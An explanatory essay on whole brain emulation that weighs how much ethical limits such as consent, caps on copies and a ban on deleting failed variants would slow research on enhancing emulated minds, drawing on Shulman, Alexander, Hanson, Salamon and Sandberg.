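# How much ethical limits would slow research on enhancing emulated minds

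## Enhancement research on emulated people and the limits at issue

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond to one another, and build a computer model that thinks and acts as the original would. No one has done this for a human being, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have discussed it for decades, partly because an emulated person, like other software, would be easy to copy and change.

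That ease allows research on enhancement, the search for changes that would make an emulated person remember more, learn faster or reason better. A laboratory without scruples could copy its subject thousands of times, alter each copy differently, keep the best and delete the rest. A scrupulous laboratory would give up some of this and would probably take longer to make the same progress. Nobody can measure how much longer until there are emulations to study.

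### What an emulation is

The usual definition of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which distinguishes it from simulation. A brain can be described by its state x at each moment and a rule f that turns the present state and the input I into the next state: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, within some tolerance. An emulation has to produce them by the same rule f, up to a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and possibly chaotic, so no model will track one exactly, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept behaviour within the range the original might have shown.

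*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between an emulation and a mimic with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for enhancement because researchers can get evidence about how a brain works by changing its emulation, but not by changing a mimic.

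Enhancement research also needs a fairly advanced emulation. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success criteria, a model may show basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking states, long before it has the full human capacity to learn. Retaining one individual's memories and skills is a higher level. The web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, defines a "minimal brain emulation" by its neuron coverage, wiring, cell types and timing, but does not include learning. A laboratory that wants to improve how people learn would need much more than a minimal emulation.

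Building an emulation might not require much understanding of the brain, though. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that one could build it from a parts list and local rules without knowing why any piece of cortex is organised as it is. The builders could then change any synapse (the junction between two neurons) but would still have little idea which changes would help.

Sandberg and Bostrom left aside the separate question of whether an emulation would have experiences. Ethical limits make sense if it might. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, had earlier proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat emulated animals.

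### Copying, pausing, restoring and speeding up

An emulation's state at any instant is a very long list of numbers. An operator pauses the emulation by no longer updating the list, and the subject notices nothing. Saving the list makes a snapshot. Loading an old snapshot in place of the current state returns the emulation to that earlier moment, with no memory of anything since. Loading a snapshot onto a second machine makes a copy, which has the same past as the original but diverges from it as their experiences differ.

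An emulation's speed depends on how many updates the hardware performs each second. An emulation running at ten times biological speed lives through a year in about five weeks. Bradley and Saad describe a fictional emulation, Emma, whose makers put her through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. Her makers also keep restoring her to whichever state works best. For office tasks, this is a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Speed can also burden the subject. Gizmodo asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside.

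An emulated person can be enhanced by editing or by training. An edit is a deliberate change to the emulation itself. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) lists software equivalents of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. An edit might make one type of receptor more sensitive throughout the brain, add connections between two regions, or change how all synapses strengthen with use. Training varies the emulation's experience without editing its software, for example by having a thousand copies of one person study the same language by a thousand methods. A variant is a copy that has been edited or trained differently.

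### One round of an enhancement program

Suppose researchers want to improve working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. They draw up 1,000 candidate edits, load one snapshot of the subject 1,000 times, and apply a different edit to each copy. They also run some unedited copies for comparison. All the copies spend a subjective month studying and practicing, which takes three days at ten times biological speed, and then take a battery of tests.

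Shulman, who proposed experiments of this kind on thousands or millions of copies, expects most alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. A few variants will score well, but the top score out of 1,000 noisy results is nearly always partly due to chance, so the staff apply the leading edits to fresh copies and test again. They may also try the edits on emulations of other people, because Shulman notes that some improvements will work only in the brain where they were found. The best variant becomes the template for the next round, and the staff delete the others and reuse the hardware.

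An unrestricted program is one that works this way, limited only by its hardware and skill. A restrained program has the same hardware and staff but accepts stated ethical limits on what it does to emulations.

### Where emulation stands in late 2026

No human or mouse emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on both as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The largest whole-brain connectome, or map of neurons and their connections, belongs to a male fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of human labour, even with artificial intelligence doing much of the tracing. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping it at the same pace would take some 23 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of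 reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping one person's brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. At the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, human proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

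A wiring map also leaves out how strongly the cells respond to one another. Recordings of living brains can help fill that in, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

The best-known demonstration of the year is still far from a complete emulation of a fly. In March the company Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the model's outputs steer the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company lists plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger as largely missing.

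Within about two weeks, a preprint showed that lifelike movement proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported its finding that a network based on the connectome of a nematode worm, which has some 300 neurons, could also drive a virtual fly's body after deep learning had fitted the network to the body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, objected to the way the news had spread. For enhancement research, the serious gap is the lack of learning, because nobody can compare training methods on a brain model that does not learn.

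Human-scale simulations exist, but they don't model any particular person. Bradley and Saad cite one of the cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. Stanford researchers want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain and train it on data they plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense unless its inner workings also matched those of a brain. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades off. Bradley and Saad add that AI could automate parts of the work and bring the date forward.

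### What restraint gives up

The round described above relies on four freedoms, and people have reasons to object to every one of them.

- The staff copy a person without asking. The copy wakes up as a research subject, with a human being's wishes and plans, and never agreed to the role.
- They run thousands of variants in parallel. If most edits do harm, a larger round means more people who are confused, ill or in pain.
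- They delete the failures. Bradley and Saad argue that to delete a copy and leave no remnant is to destroy a person, which ordinary morality counts as a serious wrong.
- They choose edits blindly. The subject runs the risk of damage although nobody has grounds to expect that the edit will do that subject any good.

A program could give up some or all of these freedoms, and how much this slows research will depend on which ones it gives up. The literature has no agreed scale for such limits, so the table uses this reference's working definitions of three sets. Each stricter set includes the conditions of the milder ones.

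| | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | the person copied | every copy as well | the subject |
| Variants in a round | no cap | at most ten | one subject at a time |
| Failed variants | stored | stored | stored |
| Outside review | none | every round | every round |
| Edits allowed | any | any that pass review | only those expected to benefit that subject |

To store a variant is to pause it and keep its snapshot so that someone could run it again later. Under any of the three sets of limits, the staff may restore a subject to an earlier state if they save the altered state first. A copy's consent is separate from the original's. The copy wakes up remembering that it said yes, but the moderate limits require the staff to ask it again before they edit it. If it refuses, it is still a person, and they may not delete it.

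Light limits barely affect the search itself. A program can still try thousands of blind edits at once, as long as it has a willing person to copy and enough storage for the snapshots. Strict limits put researchers in nearly the same position as a doctor with a single patient.

### The speed gap

The speed gap is the calendar time the restrained program needs for a given improvement, divided by the time the unrestricted program needs. If the unrestricted program takes two years to raise working memory by an agreed amount and the restrained program takes six, the gap is 3.

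The gap may change with the size of the improvement, so a single number can mislead. The gap could be a constant multiple, as when every round yields a third as much progress. It could also come from a fixed delay d, such as the time needed to set up a review board and agree on tests. The gap is then 1 + d/T, where T is the unrestricted program's time, and it shrinks as the goals grow. Or there could be a ceiling, a level of improvement that the restrained program never reaches. The table gives one invented example of each: a multiple of 3, a delay of two years, and a ceiling at the level that the unrestricted program reaches in its tenth year.

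| Unrestricted program | Multiple of 3 | Delay of 2 years | Ceiling at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years (gap 3) | 3 years (gap 3) | 1 year (gap 1) |
| 5 years | 15 years (gap 3) | 7 years (gap 1.4) | 5 years (gap 1) |
| 20 years | 60 years (gap 3) | 22 years (gap 1.1) | never |

Early results would be a poor guide to which pattern holds, because after the first small improvement the multiple and the delay look identical and the ceiling looks like no loss. A ceiling is most plausible under strict limits, because two edits might each do harm alone and help only in combination. A program allowed to make only beneficial edits would miss such a pair unless theory had predicted it.

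Computing hardware limits even the unrestricted program. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. A thousand variants at biological speed would therefore need 10^22 operations a second and one to three exabytes, and the round described earlier, at ten times that speed, would need 10^23 operations a second. On a given machine, the number of variants multiplied by their speed cannot exceed a fixed total. A machine that can run 1,000 variants at biological speed could in principle run ten at a hundred times that speed, so a program under moderate limits might partly make up for having fewer variants by running them faster. The hardware may not allow the full speedup, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottlenecks are now memory and the rate at which processors exchange data, and adding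 processors to a single brain does little to ease the data-exchange bottleneck.

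## The view that restraint would cost most of the speed

The case that ethical limits would badly slow enhancement comes mainly from two writers who were not trying to measure the slowdown. Shulman was asking what sort of emulated society would win out under competition. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, was reviewing *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy staffed by emulations, in his essay *Book Review* (2016). Both describe a fast program without recommending it, and leave the reader to infer how a careful one would fare. Shulman warns that competition could push people into edits that raise the risk of insanity or change what they value, and Alexander fears that employers would drug emulated workers until they had little humanity left.

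### Shulman's generations

Shulman's paper is about superorganisms, his word for groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He asks what such a group could do that self-interested emulations would refuse. For instance, it could save a worker's state when she is most rested, load a fresh copy for every short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but the gain comes only once. He expects more from enhancement because its gains accumulate.

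The enhancement round described earlier follows Shulman's scheme, which works like selective breeding in that the best copies of each generation become the template for the next. Shulman begins with education, where the copies differ only in how they are taught, and then extends the method to edits.

Shulman expects most edits to do harm, so every generation produces many failures for each success. He also holds that the ability to delete the failures and reassign their computing power would be "essential to make such explorations feasible". Taken literally, this means that a program without deletion would hardly get started. Superorganisms interest him because their members would accept deletion.

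Later writers repeated the scheme with small additions. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) has the experimenters delete copies whose edits made no difference as well as those whose edits did harm. He adds that some edits could cause problems that appear only in the long term, so each copy might need intensive tests over an extended period. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, compared the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' slang for software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. But she argued that "if evolution can try variations, so can we." She also noted that one success can make up for a great many failures, because the owners can copy a version that works onto all their hardware at once.

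If ethical limits make every generation of enhancement take three times as long, the restrained program takes three times as long to reach any given level of performance. Accumulating gains make the slowdown look much larger. Suppose each generation raises performance by 1%. When the unrestricted program has finished 300 generations, its emulations perform about 20 times as well as the original. The restrained program has finished only 100 by then, and its emulations perform 2.7 times as well. The slowdown is still threefold if the improved emulations join the staff and speed up the research, provided the limits slow the work by the same factor at every level of performance.

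Shulman also thinks the slower side would lose out to its competitors. In an earlier essay, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), he argued that even a small edge in productivity would let one template outbid the others for hardware and drive them out of the labour market. In his 2010 paper, he applies similar reasoning to countries. If an emulation economy doubles every few weeks, a country that forbids the fast methods could soon be at the mercy of one that allows them, and might drop its rules to avoid this. This is a reason to care about the speed gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is large, because such a race could start even if one side were only 1.5 times as fast as the other.

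### Alexander's trials on copies

Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when emulations arrive, and will be able to make only a limited set of tweaks. Alexander grants that understanding will be poor but thinks tweaks could still achieve a lot. He observes that someone who knows nothing about web design can usually work out how to change a page's background colour by experimenting with the code.

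He argues that brain science is held back now because it is very hard to open a living brain and alter it without killing the patient, and because the authorities would object on ethical grounds. Emulation could remove both obstacles. Researchers could make thousands of copies of a subject, run randomized controlled trials on them, and use a saved copy to restore any subject who died.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign subjects to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, and need enough of them for the differences between people to average out. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² subjects, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation therefore takes 64 people per group. Copies of one person all start out the same, so if lasting differences between people account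 for 90% of the variance in scores, a trial on copies needs only seven or eight per group. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), the blogger and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky likewise expects experiments on copies to be smaller, cheaper and more definitive than today's. However, the results may hold only for the person copied.

Small trials also help the scrupulous laboratory. The moderate limits allow it ten variants in a round, which is enough to test one edit properly. A laboratory with 1,000 variants could test more than a hundred edits in the same way at once.

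Alexander compares research on emulations with research on living patients, which weakens his argument as a case against restraint. A restrained program would still avoid the practical difficulty of working on a living brain, since it can alter a single synapse without surgery, record every neuron and undo an edit that goes wrong. It differs from the unrestricted program only in its ethical limits, and Alexander does not estimate how much of today's slowness comes from ethics and how much from that practical difficulty. His method also does not depend on deletion, because reloading a subject from a backup restores someone. Even the strict limits permit this if the staff first save the altered state.

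### The argument premise by premise

Put together, the two accounts support an argument with four premises:

1. Useful edits are rare.
2. Researchers can find them only by trying them on emulations.
3. Trials can run side by side, so a program that runs more variants makes faster progress.
4. Failed variants take up hardware that new trials need.

If all four are true, a program loses most of its speed if it is allowed to run only a few variants or is forbidden to get rid of the failed ones.

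The speed gap depends on the hit rate, the share of tested edits that turn out to be useful, and nobody has data on it. Shulman's "most cases" is consistent with a hit rate of one in five or one in a million, which would lead to very different speed gaps. The rate would also depend on the kind of change. Different ways of teaching a language are unlikely to drive many copies mad, whereas random changes to how synapses strengthen might ruin nearly all of them.

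Whether researchers can find useful edits only by trial and error is also an empirical question, and the answer could change as research goes on. Sotala gives the main reason to expect a lot of blind trial and error. A mind has to understand its own architecture to choose sensible changes, and people may learn to emulate brains before they understand them. Researchers would then have to try very many edits with little idea of which will help. Alexander's own best example, however, needs much less of this. He imagines the software equivalent of a stimulant such as Adderall, applied to only some brain regions, with no body to suffer side effects. Psychiatrists already know roughly what stimulants do, so a laboratory that began with known drugs would have a short list of promising edits that even a small research program could test.

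Even that example might need long tests to judge. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that mind-wandering takes time from the task at hand but also helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. An edit that improved a variant's score on a week of focused work could therefore make it a worse researcher over a year.

How far trials can run in parallel depends partly on engineering. With enough hardware, a laboratory can test 1,000 edits on separate copies in the time it takes to test one. It cannot run successive generations at the same time, because each starts from the winner of the last. It may also be unable to combine what the copies have learned. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that there may be no easy way to merge emulations that have adapted to different tasks into a single mind. If 1,000 copies each learn something useful in a different way, the next template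 may keep only what one of them learned. Edits are easier to combine because staff can apply two successful ones to the same snapshot, but they would have to test whether the two work together.

Shulman's claim about deletion conflates stopping an emulation with erasing it. Stopping a failed emulation frees its processors, while erasing it frees only the storage that holds its snapshot. A program that may stop its failures but not erase them can therefore start the next round at once, and its only added cost is storage. Deletion is essential in Shulman's sense only if storage is too scarce or if the failures have a right to go on living. Whether they have that right is a moral question, which experiments cannot settle.

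Such a right could stop the program, depending on how fast the failed variants ran afterward. The round described earlier had 1,000 variants running at ten times biological speed, which takes as much computing as 10,000 people at ordinary speed. If everyone who failed went on living at ordinary speed, each round would permanently occupy a tenth of the machine. After ten rounds there would be no room for an eleventh until the program bought more hardware. Karnofsky suggests that copies made for a temporary task could instead retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. At a hundredth of ordinary speed, the failures from all ten rounds would need only 1% of the machine's processing power.

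### What a tenfold gap would require

Neither Shulman nor Alexander puts a number on the slowdown. Shulman's "severalfold" describes the gain from always using rested workers and has no bearing on how long a restrained program would take. Still, we can work out roughly what would have to be true for the gap to reach a factor of ten.

The light limits barely affect the search, so they could hardly produce a tenfold gap. The moderate limits could, if useful edits are rare enough. Suppose the capped program tests ten variants a round and the unrestricted program tests 1,000, each with a different edit. Assume also that the tests reliably spot a useful edit and that both programs need one before they can move on. If one edit in ten is useful, the capped program needs about 1.5 rounds on average to find one, while the unrestricted program needs one round, so the gap is 1.5-fold. If one in a hundred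 is useful, the capped program needs slightly more than ten rounds, and the gap passes tenfold. As useful edits become rarer still, the gap approaches 100-fold, the ratio of variants tested per round. The gap could also exceed tenfold when useful edits are more common, if the unrestricted program can combine dozens of them from the same round.

These figures assume that a round takes the same time in both programs. If the restrained program could turn all its spare hardware into speed, it would close even the largest of these gaps. A tenfold gap is therefore possible only if it can't do so, which is plausible given the limits on memory and data exchange. But at a hit rate of one in a hundred, just doubling the speed of its variants would reduce the gap to about fivefold.

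Search must also take up most of the unrestricted program's time. If the program spends half its time on work that the limits don't affect, such as writing tests and analysing results, search has to become 19 times slower before the whole program takes ten times as long. The restrained program must also lack a good way to screen edits before running them. If it could raise the hit rate among the edits it tests from one in a thousand to one in ten, it would again need only about 1.5 rounds for each useful edit.

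Under the strict limits, a tenfold or much larger gap in speed is easy to believe. A program that may make only edits it expects to benefit the subject cannot try edits at random, because if most edits do harm, it has no reason to expect a random one to help. Its progress would depend entirely on how well theory, or models unlikely to have experiences, could predict an edit's effects.

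## The view that brute-force search would gain little

Hanson expects much less from blind editing than Shulman or Alexander does. He was not defending ethical limits, but if he is right, a program that gave up mass trials would lose little, because they would not have found much. Several of his reasons come from a dispute about artificial intelligence, in which he argued against a "hard takeoff", where a single system improves so fast that it outclasses everyone else within days or weeks. They apply to emulations because they concern how complex systems improve.

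### Many modules, small improvements

*A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, interview notes published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives Hanson's main reason for thinking brute-force search would gain little. He thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less an improvement to any one adds to the whole. If a task passes through 100 modules that each take the same time, an edit that doubles the speed of one module shortens the task by 0.5%. With five modules, the same edit would shorten it by 10%.

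Hanson compares the brain to ecosystems, economies and large software systems, which typically improve through many small changes to details and seldom through a central redesign. People who expect larger gains point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which could suggest that a single quality underlies them all. In a passage of *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), Hanson instead attributes the correlation to many distinct modules contributing to each task.

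The arithmetic applies only to edits that improve one module. The software equivalent of a drug, or a change to the rule by which synapses strengthen, would act on the whole brain. Such an edit could improve many modules at once, although a setting that suits one may be wrong for another.

Small changes can also add up. One scenario in *The Age of Em* has 1,000 useful "mind tweaks" available. If each raised performance by 0.1% and they all worked together, performance would improve 2.7-fold. But such small effects are hard to detect. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting an effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation takes about 6,400 different people in each group. Copies of one person would need a tenth as many, about 640 per group, if lasting differences between people again account for 90% of the variance in scores. The test would therefore need 1,280 copies in total. A round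 of 1,000 variants would be too small to test even one such edit properly, and a program capped at ten variants would need 128 rounds.

Tiny effects therefore slow both programs without closing the gap between them. The gap is small only if most progress comes from something other than blind search, such as a better theory of the brain. A restrained program that gets nothing from search but keeps pace in everything else has a speed gap of 1.1 if search supplies a tenth of the unrestricted program's progress, and 10 if search supplies nine-tenths.

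### Old software and tangled brains

Hanson's second reason is that full access to a system doesn't make it easy to improve. In June 2016 he debated this on a mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought researchers could strip an emulation of its accumulated clutter and keep the important memories. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked him to imagine receiving dozens of decades-old financial programs as object code, the raw instructions a machine runs, without the readable source code. Anyone could change any instruction, but using these examples to work out how to build a clean, general financial system would still be very hard.

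Smigrodzki replied that the comparison was unfair, because human brains are all variations on one design, whole sciences exist to describe them, and they organise themselves from fairly few principles. He also took brain-machine interfaces as evidence that the brain divides into usable parts, since a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large stretches of the nervous system and still move a limb. Hanson answered that one result did not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knew whether a few principles were enough without a mass of other detail. He said that programmers try to rejuvenate old systems by refactoring, or reorganising the code without changing what it does, but that this is very hard and has had only limited success.

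*How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post by Hanson, gives a reason why brains should be harder to edit than software. A programmer with plenty of computer memory can write a new, self-contained piece of code from scratch. Evolution could not, because brain tissue is bulky and uses a lot of energy, so it had to keep reorganising what was already there. Over a very long time, this produced a well-integrated system with dense connections everywhere. Programmers can usually predict what a small edit will do because they keep the parts of a program fairly separate. In a brain, a change in one place is more likely to force changes in many others.

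The same post, however, weakens the comparison with legacy software. Hanson says that software "rots", becoming more fragile and harder to change as people adapt it, and he still argued this in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview. But he sees little sign of rot in the older brain systems that people use to learn, and he describes brains as much more robust to local damage than software. Robustness would make blind edits safer for the subjects, since more of the edits would do nothing noticeable, but it would not make useful edits more common.

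### What evolution has already tried

Alexander predicted that employers would soon remove emulated workers' interest in sex and everything else unrelated to the job. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits and brain modules exist because they once helped people compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He made a similar point against Shulman's loyal superorganisms in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

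This is a good reason to distrust edits that raise one score by suppressing something else, but a weaker objection to edits that evolution ruled out because they required a larger brain or more energy. An emulated brain does not have to fit through a birth canal or be fed, and *The Age of Em* itself allows that emulations may expand particular brain regions. If useful edits are concentrated where limits on size and energy once ruled them out, researchers have some idea of where to look, which helps a program that tests few variants as much as one that tests thousands.

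### The other uses of the hardware

Even if blind search works, it may be a poor use of computers, because each failed variant occupies hardware that could have run a productive emulation. The round described earlier, in which 1,000 variants each live through a month, uses 83 years of subjective time. Suppose one round in a hundred finds an edit that makes workers 1% more productive. Emulations with the edit must then do 830,000 years of work before their extra output makes up for the time spent searching. A workforce of one million would take ten months, and a workforce of 1,000 would take 830 years.

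The argument from opportunity cost is therefore strong when emulations are few and expensive, and much weaker once there are millions of them. A reader's comment under *Alexander on Age of Em* describes how an edit could be profitable in the later period. If a company edits an emulation to do the same work with 10% less processing power, copies of it could take over a whole industry, and the company could charge them 5% of their wages. But Hanson told Open Philanthropy that innovations tend to apply within a fairly narrow field. This suggests a limit on the profit, since fewer workers would repay the cost of an edit that helps only contract lawyers.

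Hanson does expect trial and error to reduce the computing power that emulations need. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a reply to him, quotes his forecast that developers would try many ways of cutting corners, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He expected "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" to come easily at first and then quickly become hard to find. These gains would not make the emulations think better, but they would let both programs run more of them on the same machine. A restrained program should also be able to find the easy gains, since by definition they do not take many trials.

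Restraint also gives up less because the unused hardware can do other work. A program that runs ten variants while its rival runs 1,000 at the same speed on the same hardware has 99% of its machine free for tasks such as analysing results or running simpler models of the brain. It loses the difference between what it would have learned from the extra variants and what it gains from this other work. If Hanson is right about blind editing, that difference could be small or even favour the restrained program.

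### Salamon's reply

Salamon, who made the comparison with spaghetti code, accepts much of Hanson's description and says an emulation is probably not designed for modular self-improvement. She still expects people to succeed as evolution did, by trying variations, and she would vary education as well as biology.

Evolution shows that blind search can work, but it took a long time. A laboratory that tests 1,000 variants every three days would test about 120,000 a year. More than 100 billion people have been born, and the laboratory would need over 800,000 years to test that many variants. It could select directly for the ability it wanted and start every variant from the same brain. This would make its search far more efficient than evolution, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to make up for testing so many fewer variants.

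Evolution also differs from a laboratory search because it alters genes, and the brain can then adjust to the changes as it grows. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, doubted that early emulation technology could model brain development correctly. Without such a model, a laboratory would be altering adult brains, and evolution's record is little evidence of how often that helps. This objection does not apply to the educational half of Salamon's proposal. Teaching already improves people, and a bad course is unlikely to do a copy much lasting harm.

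Salamon also warns that once people start editing brains, "the brains can become inhuman fast". She does not explain how, but selection on test scores would be one way. A program that picks the variant with the best memory also keeps whatever else the edit changed, and after dozens of rounds the template may carry dozens of untested changes to its feelings and values. Hanson had also worried about values, writing in 1994 that crude equivalents of drugs, or even torture, could change uploads' values faster if experimenters could rerun each trial from an identical starting point. He did not advocate this, but thought that if it worked someone would probably do it.

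Either program would have to guard against this if it wanted a template it could trust, and the check takes time. Suppose staff watch each promising variant for a subjective year before building on it, which takes about five weeks at ten times biological speed. Suppose also that the unrestricted program needs one three-day round to find a useful edit and the restrained program needs ten. The check would then cut the unrestricted program's speed advantage from a factor of 10 to 1.7, because each step would take it about 39 days and the restrained program about 66. The unrestricted program would recover some of its lead if most candidates failed the check, because it could watch many at once. It could also skip the check, at the risk of having to return to an old snapshot and discard months of work.

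### A dispute about how the effects are distributed

Both camps can agree that most blind edits do harm, but they disagree about the rare edits that help. Shulman's scheme of breeding from the best copies would work quickly if the best of 1,000 variants were clearly better than the original and the next round could improve on it again. On Hanson's account, the best of 1,000 would be barely better, and much of its apparent lead would be luck. Settling the dispute would require measuring how much better the best variants are, which no one has yet been able to do.

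The indirect evidence can be read either way. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, yet humans achieved far more, which suggests that a few changes to a brain can have enormous effects. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson agrees that the difference is modest but credits most of the human advantage to culture. He argues that a small change in the brain took our ancestors past a threshold at which they could share what they learned, which allowed knowledge to accumulate. If so, a similar change to an emulation that already has human culture might achieve much less.

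Both camps also assume that the people who first build emulations will not understand them. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* questions this. It contrasts copying a brain neuron by neuron with first working out what its parts do, and in the comments its author expects any emulations to come by the second route. Researchers would then not have to "change random bits". Neither program would rely on blind edits, so the distribution of their effects would matter much less.

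If editing is blind at first, researchers could measure how often edits do harm much sooner than they could find out whether a few edits are very good. If they try ten edits and none is useful, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 26% of possible edits are useful. After 1,000 failures, that upper limit falls to 0.3%. An unrestricted program would run those 1,000 trials in its first round, while one limited to ten variants per round would need a hundred rounds.

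## The view that consent and research rules would let most of the work proceed

If blind search turns out to be valuable, a scrupulous laboratory might still be able to use it. The enhancement round described earlier is wrong largely because nobody asked the subjects. The laboratory could look for people who agree to be copied, edited and even deleted. It could also adopt rules like those for animal experiments, which allow research but limit the suffering it causes.

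### People who would accept deletion

Shulman thinks some people today have beliefs or values that would make them as willing to accept deletion as the members of his superorganisms.

The relevant beliefs are about personal identity. Most of us assume that surviving means that someone in the future will be us. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is what he called Relation R, rather than identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier plan. Continuity is a chain of strongly connected stages, so an old woman can be continuous with a girl whose life she has mostly forgotten. A person can have this relation to several copies of herself, since each remembers her past and shares her plans.

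Suppose a laboratory takes a snapshot of a subject in the evening, deletes her the next morning and starts a new copy from the snapshot. Shulman, who takes the comparison from Hanson, suggests that someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might find this no worse than forgetting a night of drinking.

Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman notes that the question covered only "copy-descendants", the people someone turns into, and not "copy-siblings", who branched off from the same person. When a failed variant is deleted, only its copy-siblings remain, and none of them will remember its time in the laboratory.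 Someone could therefore willingly use the teletransporter and still regard deleting a variant as a death.

The comparison with a forgotten night also gets weaker the longer a variant runs. Each failed variant in the round described earlier would lose a month, but one that the staff watched for a subjective year before rejecting it would lose that whole year. Large edits to a variant's character also weaken the comparison, because the variant then has less in common with the copies that outlive it.

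Shulman's other reason that emulations might volunteer does not depend on any theory of identity, since they could believe that deletion is death and still accept it for the sake of the research. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more good.

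A program would not need many volunteers, because it could copy them. If one adult in a million were willing, there would be several thousand candidates. The program might have to turn away some of the most eager, because *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first people uploaded not be too close to the research, in case they feel obliged to take part.

The same ease of copying makes consent less reassuring. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not be made to work without consenting. But they consider consent "not reliably sufficient" to protect such minds, partly because one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

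Someone who is willing to be deleted may also not be willing to suffer. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people working on preserving the dead for possible revival, notes that someone might worry more about the safety of emulations if she thinks her emulation would be her. A volunteer who identifies with her copies has less reason to fear their deletion but more reason to fear any suffering in the month before it.

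### Rules for humane experiments

Sandberg's principle of analogy would protect emulations whether or not they could consent. Researchers would assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it models, and treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real one's. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg allows exceptions if there is evidence against the assumption, such as electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would suggest that the model is not close.

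In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he also suggests preventing suffering by giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. A virtual painkiller could work better than a real one because the operator can remove the signals that correspond to pain. He adds that early scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he has also said that virtual environments might be too boring and need improvement.

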